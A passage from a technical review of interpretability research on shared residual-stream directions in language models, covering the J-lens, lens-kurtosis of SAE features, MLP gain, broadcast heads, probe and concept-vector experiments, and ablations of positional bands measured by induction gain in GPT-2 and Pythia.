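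Many heads can put a lot of their weight on a direction that also has large activations, and this may be what happens in Pythia-6.9B. The selection rule alone cannot explain the overlap there, because both bands first had to be among the ten strongest in the weights.

But the rule may have increased the overlap. The estimated positional matrix for the Pythia models includes the start token. If that token has a massive activation, it accounts for nearly all of the matrix, and the ratio will be higher for the bands that carry the activation. Those bands would mark the start of a text but might not distinguish later positions from one another. Repeating the estimate without the start token would show how much of the overlap this explains. The GPT-2 models do not have this problem, since their positional matrix comes from the weights. In all three, the selected plane has little in common with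 the outlier dimensions.

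## Testing whether a candidate set of directions is widely read

Reader-writer PCA uses the weights to find a few directions. We can also choose a set of directions for some other reason, then test whether the weights align with it more than with comparable sets. We have to choose the comparison sets carefully, because a set can score higher than random ones for reasons unrelated to sharing between circuits.

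Gurnee and colleagues tested whether neurons and attention heads in Claude Sonnet 4.5 connect more to the model's J-lens vectors than to other directions.

### From a layer to the words it can produce

Suppose we add a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The later layers respond to the change, and attention can carry its effects to later positions. If δ is small enough, the final stream at position t′ changes by approximately

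(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix in front of δ is the Jacobian. It lists how fast each coordinate of the final stream changes with each coordinate of the earlier one.

The Jacobian differs between prompts, because attention patterns and neurons respond differently to different text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

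J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Effects that recur across many contexts survive the averaging, while effects that depend on one particular prompt tend to cancel out.

If we leave out the final normalisation, multiplying J_ℓ δ by the unembedding matrix W_U gives the average change in the token scores, W_U J_ℓ δ. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is one token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ. The token's score changes by the dot product of this vector with δ, so a change along the vector raises the score more than any other change of the same length.

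For example, take a stream two numbers wide, in which the later layers add half of the second coordinate to the first:

J_ℓ = [1, 0.5; 0, 1]

If the unembedding row for "spider" is (1, 0), its J-lens vector is (1, 0.5). The second coordinate matters because later layers turn part of it into the first. The logit lens treats J_ℓ as the identity matrix, so it uses (1, 0) and leaves out this contribution.

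To read an activation h, one computes softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)) and sorts the tokens by score. The result is a list of tokens that h would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later.

For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped the calculation one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings. They also tried holding the attention patterns fixed, using medians instead of means, and counting only the effect on the current position, and all these versions gave fairly similar readings. With as few as ten prompts, the J-lens recovered known intermediate concepts better than the logit lens did.

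### The J-space and its layers

The J-lens vectors may together span the whole residual stream, so the J-space is limited to activations that are non-negative combinations of at most k of them. Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. It is not a subspace, because the sum of two activations in it may need more than k vectors.

The usual limit of 25 vectors comes from a measurement by Gurnee and colleagues. They approximated activations with increasing numbers of J-lens vectors, until adding another improved the approximation less than adding another random direction did in a control set. The median number of vectors at that point was near zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the middle layers. Even in the middle layers, the J-lens vectors never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what the random set explained.

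Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 concepts. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, that several vectors may describe the same object or scene. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of those words appeared in the J-lens at once across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. In another of the responses, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that the count may also be too low, because many concepts have no single-token name and the J-lens may miss them.

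Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth and call the J-space's working range, between about layers 38 and 92, the workspace. Several measurements change near its edges. Before the workspace, the J-lens readings look random and almost never include the model's next token. Inside the workspace, a few words dominate the readings and often stay the same over neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the readings become predictions of the next token.

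All these measurements use the J-lens, so the range might only show where the lens works. To check this without the lens, the researchers mixed the embeddings of two country names in different proportions, put the mixture into ordinary sentences, and measured how close each layer's activation was to the activation for either name alone. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some proportion. The model's processing therefore does change near the start of the range. But the boundaries may be less sharp than they appear, because the researchers sampled only 25 layers and found more gradual transitions in some models.

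### Lens-kurtosis

The same weight tests can be run on SAE features, provided we can tell which of them are close to the J-space. Any feature might be a combination of J-lens vectors, so Gurnee and colleagues ask instead whether the feature favours a few tokens strongly. They pass its decoder direction through the J-lens to get a score for every token, and calculate the excess kurtosis of these scores:

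κ = average of ((s − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

The fourth power gives extreme scores a lot of weight. If the scores follow a bell curve, κ is 0. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 tokens have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other ten tokens all score 10. Then κ is about 7.7, although only one token in a thousand stands out.

Multiplying a feature's direction by a constant doesn't change κ, so κ measures how sharply the feature singles out certain tokens, regardless of how large its effect on them is. In Sonnet 4.5, a feature for numeric limits has a κ of 20.9, higher than that of 99.9% of features, while a feature for section headings in academic papers has a κ of 0.3.

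The researchers sorted the features by κ and drew 2,000 from each of six groups: the top 1 per cent, 1–5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–50, and the bottom 50 per cent. A high κ does not prove that a feature belongs to a shared format, because features that simply make the model output a particular word next also have high κ.

### How strongly an MLP responds

The simplest test is to give a direction to the next layer's MLP as its only input and measure the length of the output. Gurnee and colleagues define the gain of a unit direction v as

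‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(u)‖ over random directions u

A gain of 1 means that the MLP responds to v about as much as to a typical random direction.

For J-lens vectors, the median gain is close to 1 before layer 38, rises to about 10 in the workspace layers, and falls again near the output. The write directions of neurons in the preceding layer serve as a control, and their gain stays close to 1 throughout. The MLP therefore does not amplify every direction that an earlier component writes. Among the SAE features, those with the highest κ have the highest gain, and those in the bottom half by κ have a gain close to 1.

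In the early workspace layers, the SAE features in the top 1 per cent by κ have even higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some of these features are closer to the directions the model uses, because a J-lens vector can represent only a single token.

To measure how widely the neurons read these directions, we have to look at each neuron separately, because the gain does not show how many respond. One neuron with a very large output and thousands of neurons with modest outputs can produce vectors of the same length.

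### Which directions the neurons match

For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the cosine between its read direction and each of the 12,000 SAE features in the six groups, then recorded which group contained the best match. They did the same for the write directions. If neurons were no more aligned with one group than another, each group would contain the best match for about 17 per cent of them.

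In the early workspace layers, the group with the highest κ won up to 42 per cent of the read directions, compared with 6 per cent for the group with the lowest. The other groups fell in between, in order of κ. The order was the same for write directions, but the advantage of high-κ groups was largest in the late workspace layers.

A version of the test without SAE features gave a similar result. It compared J-lens vectors with an equal number of neuron directions from adjacent layers, so the J-lens vectors would win half of the neurons by chance. They won about 15 per cent before the workspace and 60 to 65 per cent within it.

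The 15 per cent is far below chance. This may be because the early J-lens vectors nearly all lie in a small subspace, and a group of crowded directions is less likely to contain a neuron's best match. If so, the result also depends on how spread out each group is, and one sixth may not be the right chance level for the six SAE groups. Applying the same random rotation to all six groups would give a better baseline, because it would preserve how spread out they are while removing any relation to the weights.

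The test also measures how widely the group is read as a whole, not how widely each direction in it is read. In a hypothetical layer with 40,000 neurons, 42 per cent would be 16,800 neurons, an average of 8.4 for each of the 2,000 directions in the top group. Those neurons could be spread evenly across the directions, or most of them could match a few dozen. Either result would support the idea that neurons favour this kind of direction, but only the second would show that some individual directions have many readers.

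In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate direction connects to the neurons. They set a threshold at the absolute cosine that a random direction exceeds with only one neuron in a thousand. For each candidate, they added up the squared cosines of all neurons above this threshold, which they call the tail energy, and divided this total by the average for random directions.

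In the workspace layers, J-lens vectors had much more tail energy than random directions, while the write directions of neurons had about as much as random directions. The tail energy of SAE features again followed the order of their κ. As in the matching test, reading was strongest early in the workspace and writing later.

The threshold removes most of the overlap that random directions have with neurons, but the total still doesn't distinguish a strong match with one neuron from weaker matches with many. In GPT-2 small, the threshold would be about 0.12. A random direction would exceed it with around three of the 3,072 neurons in a layer, for a total of about 0.05. A direction that matched one neuron perfectly would have a total of about 1, or 20 times the random level, and so would a direction that had a cosine of 0.2 with each of 25 neurons.

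### Heads that copy the directions to other positions

MLPs work on one token position at a time, so Gurnee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that carry J-lens vectors from one position to another. They scored each head on two properties of its OV matrix.

The head's gain is the average length of W_OV v over a set of directions, divided by its average for random directions. A head with high gain could still change the information it passes on, for example by turning the direction for "France" into the one for "China", so the researchers also measured label preservation. For each direction v_i, they ranked every direction in the set by similarity to W_OV v_i and scored v_i as 1 divided by its rank. The head's score is the average over the set, compared with its score on random directions, so a head that copies everything gets zero.

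They ranked all heads in the workspace layers on both measures, scored each head by the worse of its two ranks, and called the best 1 per cent the broadcast heads. Deleting these heads disturbs the J-lens readings more than deleting other heads from the same layers.

Choosing the best 1 per cent of heads always produces high scores, so the researchers repeated the selection for several other sets of directions. One was a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, which keeps the angles between them and the number of dimensions they occupy but changes how they relate to the weights. The others were SAE features with high and middling κ, and the write directions of neurons. On both measures, the heads selected for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher than those selected for any other set.

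Most of the broadcast heads are in the first half of the workspace, where the J-lens vectors occupy relatively few dimensions and a single head can carry more of them. The rotated copy is a particularly useful control because it occupies just as few dimensions, so low dimensionality alone cannot explain the higher scores.

Butlin and colleagues still find the result inconclusive because the scores are averages. A head could reach a high average by copying one part of the J-space well and ignoring the rest, or by copying most of it imprecisely. They would find the result more convincing if some heads copied the J-space more completely and accurately.

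In the appendix, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each direction by the query, key and value matrices of every head in the next layer and measured the length of each result. To measure writing, they did the same with the output matrices of the previous layer. They calculated the variance of these lengths across heads, scaled so that a random direction has an expected score of 1. They call this a composition score too, but it is different from the coupling coefficient between two heads.

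Directions close to the J-space scored far higher than other directions on the value and output matrices, but only somewhat above chance on the query and key matrices. The researchers conclude that these directions mostly carry the content that heads move and are less involved in determining where heads attend.

But variance is a poor measure of breadth. If four heads all respond to a direction with length 2, the variance is 0, even though every head reads it. If one responds with length 4 and the others with 0, the variance is 3. A high score therefore shows that some heads are specialised for the direction. This is consistent with the broadcast heads, but does not show that most heads read the J-space.

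### How much follows from the choice of vectors

Butlin and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The J-lens picks out directions that have large effects on later layers, so it is not surprising that later layers respond strongly to them. The directions could also act through different components from one another, in which case they would have little in common beyond their influence.

We can see where this problem enters by following a J-lens vector back through one MLP. Ignore attention and normalisation, and let r_n and w_n be the read and write directions of neuron n. The MLP changes the stream from h to h + Σ g(r_n·h) w_n. If v′ is a token's vector just after the MLP, the chain rule gives its vector just before it, for a single prompt:

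v = v′ + Σ g′(r_n·h) (w_n·v′) r_n

where g′ is the slope of the neuron's nonlinear function. The sum consists of the read directions of the neurons in the same MLP whose gain the test measures. If a neuron writes strongly along v′, its read direction becomes part of v. J-lens vectors should therefore match the read directions of these neurons better than random directions do, whatever format the model uses. The formula does not tell us how much of the tenfold gain comes from this.

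The same thing happens with attention heads. A head that moves information to later positions adds a multiple of W_OVᵀv′ to v. When v passes through the head again in the test, this part becomes W_OV W_OVᵀv′, whose dot product with v′ is never negative. Some label preservation therefore also comes from how the vectors are made.

The comparisons in the paper answer this objection only in part:

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
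|---|---|---|
| Random directions | chance alignment | the effect of choosing influential directions |
| Write directions of neurons | equal amplification of everything the model writes | the same effect, since nobody chose these for their influence |
| Rotated J-lens vectors, for heads only | an effect of the angles between the vectors | the same effect, since the rotation removes their influence |
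| SAE features sorted by κ | an effect limited to vectors calculated from the Jacobian | the sorting itself uses the J-lens |
| J-lens vectors before layer 38 | high gain in every layer as a result of the choice | the early vectors may be mostly noise |

The SAE features are the best evidence against the objection on the reading side. Training an autoencoder uses activations and does not involve the later layers, so the extra terms in the formula do not enter its directions. Resemblance to J-lens vectors might still explain why features with a high κ have high gain, but it alone would not explain why the top group has a higher gain than the J-lens vectors.

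The results for writing are also less open to this objection. The J-lens vectors at layer ℓ are computed from the derivatives of later layers, and the formula does not include the write directions of earlier neurons. The alignment between those write directions and the J-lens vectors is therefore a finding about the weights. It is strongest in the late workspace layers, but it is less surprising there. Training adjusts what a neuron writes according to its effect on the output, so neurons that help choose the next word would have to write along such directions anyway.

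Two further controls could separate these explanations. One is to repeat the head test with J-lens vectors that count only the effect on the current position. Gurnee and colleagues built such vectors and compared how well they recover intermediate concepts. Using them in the weight-based head test would show how much label preservation remains without the terms from attention.

The other control could use the template vectors that the researchers made for multi-token words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they averaged the activations at points where the word would naturally come next, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for the overall spread of the activations. This method uses no Jacobian, so if template vectors also had a gain of about 10, the amplification would not be a result of calculating the vectors from the later layers.

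Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a reason in another of the invited responses to expect a real connection between shared directions and tokens. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before it is clear which ones will be needed. Many circuits may later use this information, so it helps if they all read it from the same direction. Almost any direction would work, but the one that makes the model output "basketball" is a natural choice because it stays much the same across prompts and training updates can reinforce it. If only one circuit reads what another writes, however, the two do not need to use the common direction.

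This argument makes a shared format plausible, but we cannot use it to predict how strongly the weights should favour that format. Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in a space that many circuits can use. He is less convinced by the details in the part of the paper with the weight tests, because he thinks some of that evidence may have other explanations or may not hold in other models.

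### Directions outside their normal setting

The gain test gives the MLP a single direction, but a real activation contains many directions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and call the gain a first approximation.

The difference can be large, because normalisation sets the length of the whole input. In GPT-2 small, it would scale a direction v on its own to a length of about 28. A neuron whose unit-length read direction has a cosine of 0.5 with v would then receive an input of about 14. In an ordinary activation, v might account for only 1 per cent of the squared length. It would then have a length of about 2.8 and add about 1.4 to the neuron's input. If everything else in the activation added −3, the total would be about −1.6, and a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs would not respond.

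A more realistic test would add a small amount of v to activations from ordinary text and measure how much the MLP's output changes. The neuron-matching and tail-energy tests avoid the problem because they compare weights directly, without passing anything through the nonlinear function, but they can show only that a connection is available. The tail-energy test also uses random directions as its baseline, so it may count some interference that training produced.

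### What others have reproduced

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so outside researchers cannot repeat these tests on Sonnet 4.5. But they can calculate J-lens vectors for open models with code that Gurnee and colleagues released.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. They left out the first four tokens of each prompt because the activations there had unusually large norms. The similarities among J-lens vectors again divided the layers into blocks, but less cleanly than in Claude. The middle layers looked more like two or three overlapping bands than one.

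In their other experiments, the J-lens worked for problems in several languages and for recognising misspelled words, but the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the weaker model or mistakes in the replication could explain the failures. For questions that require two facts in a row, swapping the vectors for the final answers always worked better than swapping those for the intermediate concepts. This suggests that the questions were too easy to reveal a separate intermediate step.

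*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, describes a smaller test on Gemma 3 4B. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26.

Both replications support the claim that the J-lens can reveal unspoken concepts in models from other companies. They provide less support for the claim that the weights favour these directions, since the experiments Nanda lists do not include tests of MLP gain, neuron matching or broadcast heads. Computing power should not be a major obstacle to running these tests on open models. Nanda and his colleagues computed a J-lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model, from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs.

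## How shared directions differ from ordinary interpretable features

Researchers usually identify a feature by collecting passages in which a direction is strongly active and looking for a property that the passages have in common. To find out whether a direction is shared, we have to look instead at which components write to it and read from it. Wang similarly contrasts earlier research on what a neuron represents with the communication map, which shows the components that a neuron can exchange information with.

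A direction can be interpretable without being shared by many circuits, or shared without being interpretable. The stream at layer 20 depends only on the layers before it, so if we replaced all the later layers with random weights, an SAE at layer 20 would give exactly the same results. So would a probe, which is a direction fitted to detect a chosen property. But the components that used to read those directions would be gone. We could also keep every component that reads a direction and scramble the earlier layers so that the stream's value along it no longer tracked anything recognisable.

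Training makes both extremes unlikely because a model gains little from computing something that no component reads. The two properties may therefore often occur together, but each needs its own evidence.

### The four combinations

| | Many components read it | Few components read it |
|---|---|---|
| It tracks a recognisable property | the concept of limits | the loop variable in a loop that counts down; the first digit of a page range |
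| It has no settled meaning | possibly the pooled positional plane | the write direction of a neuron that responds to unrelated things |

Gurnee and colleagues found an SAE feature for limits in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is active on phrases such as "strictly positive", "in the range of 0, 1" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model is not about to write the word "limit". Its strongest J-lens tokens are all forms of that word, in more than one language. The feature represents a concept that the model could name but is not naming. It is called shared because its lens-kurtosis κ puts it in the group of features that neurons match most often. Gurnee and colleagues do not report how many components read it.

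The loop-variable and page-range features are equally easy to interpret. Both track what the researchers call bookkeeping, low-level information that helps the model process text correctly. For example, after the first number in a citation's page range, the model has to predict a dash and then a larger number. The loop feature has a κ of 0.3 and the page feature 0.5, and the J-lens tokens of both are unrelated to what they respond to. The next MLP typically responds to features with such a low κ about as much as to random directions. This is again a result for the group, so the loop feature could still have several strong readers among neurons that process code.

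A feature with a high κ is not necessarily shared either. "Motor" features are active just before the model writes a particular token, and they make that token more likely. Such a feature is easy to interpret and closely tied to the vocabulary, but it could work even if only the unembedding matrix read it. Gurnee and colleagues call a feature a motor feature if, at the places where it is most active, the token that actually comes next is among its top ten J-lens tokens more than 10 per cent of the time. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and a feature that predicts the next token 9 per cent of the time would count as a concept. The six groups in the tests of MLP gain and neuron matching were sorted by κ alone, so the top group may include some motor features.

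The positional plane only partly fits its place in the table. The attention heads as a whole put a lot of weight on it, but the totals don't show how many heads do. It also has some meaning, because Wang chose its two bands for their high share of the positional matrix relative to the token embedding. But a high share shows only that the positional matrix writes along a band. After dozens of heads have also written along the band, the amount there may no longer track position. In GPT-2 small, the plane is also mostly different from the two main directions of the positional embedding. Settling its meaning would require measuring the amount along each band on ordinary text and seeing what changes it. The other eight of the ten strongest bands may be better examples, since Wang selected them by total strength alone, which doesn't imply that they have a meaning.

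The J-lens is poorly suited to finding shared directions that have no meaning, because each of its vectors is labelled with a token. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret the top tokens at some positions and layers. They do not know whether these readings are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise.

A direction may also seem meaningless only because nobody has studied it enough. Many SAE features are dense, meaning they are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers have suspected that they are by-products of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that they often reflect meaningful representations. They tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions and together reconstruct one direction of the residual stream. An SAE that allows only non-negative strengths needs such a pair to represent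 a direction that can take both positive and negative values. Dense features are natural candidates for shared directions, but a feature can be active on many tokens and still have few readers.

Nearly all random directions are neither interpretable nor shared. A more realistic example of a direction that is neither is the write direction of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. In Sonnet 4.5, the next MLP typically responds no more strongly to neurons' write directions than to random ones, though some neurons are exceptions, such as the strongly connected pairs in GPT-2 small. A neuron whose write direction has no clear meaning can still contribute to a feature when many neurons write together.

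### How many features are close to the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues calculated κ for a million SAE features at layer 50, halfway through the model. Most had low values, and a long tail had very high ones. The researchers then counted the features in each layer whose κ exceeded a baseline. The proportion began to rise near the start of the workspace layers. With motor features excluded, it peaked at about 15 per cent of the dictionary.

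This is a proportion of dictionary entries, not of what the model represents at a given moment. Features close to the J-space activate more strongly than the average feature but, at least in the second half of the workspace, less often. The proportion also depends on how the SAE splits concepts into features. For the same model, a dictionary with a separate feature for each country will contain more features close to the J-space than one with a single feature for all countries.

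### Splitting a concept vector

A concept's representation can lie partly inside the J-space and partly outside it. To compare the two parts, Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and recorded the residual stream just before the response. They subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get one vector per concept, then approximated each vector with a non-negative combination of 16 J-lens vectors. This combination is the J-space part, and the remainder is the original vector minus the combination.

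The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length. Some of that could be due to chance, because the best 16 vectors from a large vocabulary will explain a little of any vector. In a stream 8,000 numbers wide, for example, the 16 best matches among 100,000 random directions would explain about 3 per cent. The share of variance alone therefore does not make the J-space part special.

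The J-space has more distinctive effects. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. The researchers swapped the item for another from the same category, using the J-lens vectors, the J-space parts of the concept vectors, or the remaining parts of the concept vectors.

A second experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, if a question refers to China only through a clue, the model has to identify the country before answering. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each intermediate concept. They averaged activations over prompts with different clues to the concept and different questions about it, then subtracted the average across all the intermediate concepts. This time, 25 J-lens vectors accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of a probe's variance.

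| Swapped part | Naming an item: target among the top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder acts on its own. Later layers could use it to recompute the concept and write it into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant coordinates at their original values, most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

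One weakness of the naming experiment is that the researchers scaled every change to the same length, which enlarges the J-space part about fourfold relative to the remainder. The percentages therefore compare the effects of equally long changes, not what each part contributes at its natural size. In a related experiment, the researchers injected a concept while the model was reading the prompt and asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. The remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength of the J-space part, which makes the scaling less of a concern.

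Second, the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so we would expect them to control which word it produces. The two-step questions are better evidence because the model never outputs the concept that the researchers swap, and instead has to derive the correct answer from it. The J-space part was again more effective, though by a smaller margin.

### Decodable and in use, but not named

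A probe can therefore detect a concept mainly through a part of the activation that has little effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues tested this more directly by asking the model to imagine that a text had a different property. For example, they gave it a JavaScript function with the instruction "Imagine that the following code is written in Python." They also tested verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, using 24 texts for each of the four properties.

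They took two measurements at the text's tokens. One was the J-lens reading for words that name the imagined property, such as "python". The other was a probe for the property itself, calculated as the difference between average activations on texts with and without it. They removed the probe's J-space part, using up to 25 J-lens vectors.

The instruction typically raised the J-lens reading by several standard deviations but left the probe reading within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Texts that actually had the property moved the probe reading by three to six standard deviations. The J-space could thus represent Python while the rest of the model's activations still represented the code as JavaScript.

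This part of the result is less surprising than it may seem. Python and JavaScript contain different tokens, so the probe may partly detect the tokens themselves, which no instruction can change. The researchers had also removed the J-space part of the probe, so it could hardly register a change that occurred only in J-space, though a complete probe might have.

A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Tense was therefore easy to decode even though its name was not present in the J-space.

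The model can also use a property of a passage when the property's name is not prominent in the J-space. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the name became prominent only when the question asked for it. They gave the model the same passage with two different questions. When they asked it to predict the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, "unacceptable", but no word for "adjective" appeared in the J-lens readings. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. The results were similar for a passage in British spelling. The model wrote "colour" as the next word, although a name for the dialect appeared at few or no positions. When they asked the model to identify the dialect, the name appeared at several positions.

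Gurnee and colleagues also cite Bogdan and Lindsey's finding that a model can represent the same information about a person or thing in different formats, depending on whether the text is currently discussing them or mentioned them earlier. Only the format for the one currently being discussed is accessible when someone asks the model a direct question. A probe trained on the other format could be perfectly accurate even though the model cannot use that representation to answer.

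A probe's accuracy shows only that a linear map can read the property from the model's activations. If changing the direction changes an output, the model uses the direction for that output. Neither result shows how many circuits can use the direction. A direction that the J-lens does not name could still be shared. For example, several circuits that process grammar could share a direction for tense that is unrelated to the word "past".

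### When a feature mixes two directions

The direction found by a probe or an SAE may combine a shared part with a private one. Suppose French text adds 1 to the residual stream along a direction s, which many components read, and 3 along a perpendicular direction p, which only a few neurons involved in spelling read. A probe based on the difference in mean activations would point along s + 3p. This probe would detect French well, even though only 10 per cent of its squared length lies along s.

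Scoring this probe against the weights would misrepresent its readers. A neuron that reads exactly along s has a squared cosine of 0.1 with the probe, while one that reads along p has 0.9. The few spelling neurons would therefore score highest, and each of the many readers of s would score a tenth of its real strength. An SAE could easily mix s and p in the same way. If the two are always active together, representing both with one feature reduces the number of active features it needs.

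Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that SAE features may combine parts inside and outside the J-space. So it would help to split a feature or probe into these two parts before looking for the components that read from it, and to score each part separately.

Such a split is limited by the J-lens vectors, which cover only concepts with a single-token name. For a question whose unstated intermediate step was "photosynthesis", the best J-lens reading was the fragment "phot". The template vectors, built by averaging activations before a given word, gave the whole word. Across 126 questions of this kind, the J-lens recovered the intermediate concept much less often as its name grew from one token to four, while the template vectors did about equally well at every length. A widely shared concept whose name spans several tokens could therefore end up mostly in the remainder.

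κ has a similar limitation, because it measures how strongly a direction favours particular tokens and not how many components read it. A direction that told many heads where a token stands in the text would have no reason to favour any word. Its κ could be close to zero however many heads read it. The peak of 15 per cent is therefore not an upper limit on the proportion of features that are shared.

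### Testing features by their weights

A direct test would count a feature's writers and readers. Wang's map could include SAE features alongside neurons, but Wang leaves this to future work. Turner and colleagues multiplied out the connections between features in their one-layer model, but many of the largest connections had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

*Weights Read and Write Features* tries to avoid this problem by combining weights with activity. It divides weight matrices into components that each read along one direction and write along another. For an earlier component 1 and a later component 2, the score is

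average of (g₂ e₁) × (u₁ · v₂)

where e₁ is the amount that component 1 writes along its direction u₁, v₂ is the direction that component 2 reads, and g₂ measures how much component 2 takes part on the same token. Suppose two components have directions with a cosine of 0.5 but are active together on only one token in a thousand. If their activity is 1 on those tokens, the score is 0.0005. A pair with a cosine of only 0.1 that is active together on one token in ten scores 0.01, or 20 times as much.

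The method uses these scores to rank possible connections, then checks selected ones by other means, including direct changes to the weights. It needs a separate calculation for queries and keys because they interact inside a head instead of passing information from one to the other through the stream. The score itself doesn't count readers, but one could measure how many components read a feature on real text by squaring the scores of all its possible readers and putting them into the formula for the effective number of users.

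Even this would cover only direct connections. *Through the Looking Glass* measures how a direction written into the stream before layer 3 changes a later component's input, by recording that input with and without the write. The write remains in the stream, but the layers in between respond to it and add their own writes. Near the end of the model, these responses make up almost all of the change in a component's input, and none of the linear maps fitted in the paper predicts their direction. The weights can therefore identify a feature's potential readers many layers later, but finding out what those components receive when the feature is active requires measuring their input.

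## Checking by intervention that many circuits depend on a direction

Weights show which connections are available, but to find out which ones a behaviour depends on, we have to intervene while the model is running. We can delete the direction, disable the components that use it, or replace its content. If many circuits depend on the direction, the same intervention should affect several behaviours.

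### Deleting two dimensions

Wang deletes the plane spanned by the two positional bands, which came from pooling the weights of all the heads. The two bands form the columns of a matrix V. At the input of every layer, and again before the unembedding, Wang replaces the stream vector x with

x − VVᵀx

Vᵀx gives the amount of x along each band, and multiplying by V turns these amounts into the vector to subtract from x. For a single direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a stream vector x = (1, 2, 3), the amount is 2.2. Subtracting 2.2v leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 3), which has no component along v. Wang repeats this deletion at every layer because later components could write along the bands again. A small gap remains in GPT-2 because each layer's neurons read the stream after that layer's heads have written to it, so the heads can still affect those neurons along the bands before the next deletion.

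To measure copying, Wang gives the model a start token, 128 random tokens and then an exact repeat of those 128 tokens. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The induction gain is

G = average loss in the first block − average loss in the second block

A model can predict random tokens only when they repeat, by copying them from their first occurrence. In GPT-2 small, the average loss over 32 prompts falls from 12.56 nats on the first occurrence to 0.25 on the second, a gain of 12.31. After the deletion, it falls only from 12.84 to 11.89, a gain of 0.95. The deletion therefore removes 92.3 per cent of the gain (1 − 0.95/12.31).

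Wang compared the positional bands with other planes in six models. This table gives the percentage of the induction gain that each deletion destroys:

| Model | Positional bands | Activation PCA | Outlier dimensions | Main positional directions | Random plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3 | 87.4 | 57.5 | 31.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5 | 88.5 | 71.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8 | 86.6 | −19.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
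| Pythia-160m | 95.8 | 42.0 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9 | 78.0 | 83.5 | 87.9 | 0.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5 | 84.5 | 36.5 | 68.1 | 0.2 |

The same deletions raise the loss on ordinary text by these amounts, in nats:

| Model | Positional bands | Activation PCA | Outlier dimensions | Main positional directions | Random plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.6 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
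| GPT-2 medium | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 8.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 0.0 |

Only the positional bands destroy more than 80 per cent of the gain in every model. But activation PCA destroys more than the bands do in GPT-2 medium and large, and destroys much less only in Pythia-160m. In Pythia-2.8B, the main directions of the positional matrix destroy slightly more than the bands do and damage ordinary text less.

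The negative number for GPT-2 large shows why we need both losses. Deleting the outlier dimensions raised the loss in the first block from 12.54 to 15.08 but left the loss in the second block at 0.46. The model still copied almost perfectly, and the gain grew because the model had become worse at predicting the first block.

### How selective the deletion is

The loss on ordinary text rises a lot. In the GPT-2 models it rises by 1.3 to 3.4 nats, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 4 to 30. Activation PCA does much more damage in the same models. In GPT-2 small, for example, it destroys less of the induction gain than the positional bands do, but it raises the loss on ordinary text by 7.0 nats instead of 1.6 and the loss in the first block by 5.8 nats instead of 0.3. This is good evidence that copying in GPT-2 small depends more specifically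 on the positional plane than on the plane with the most variance.

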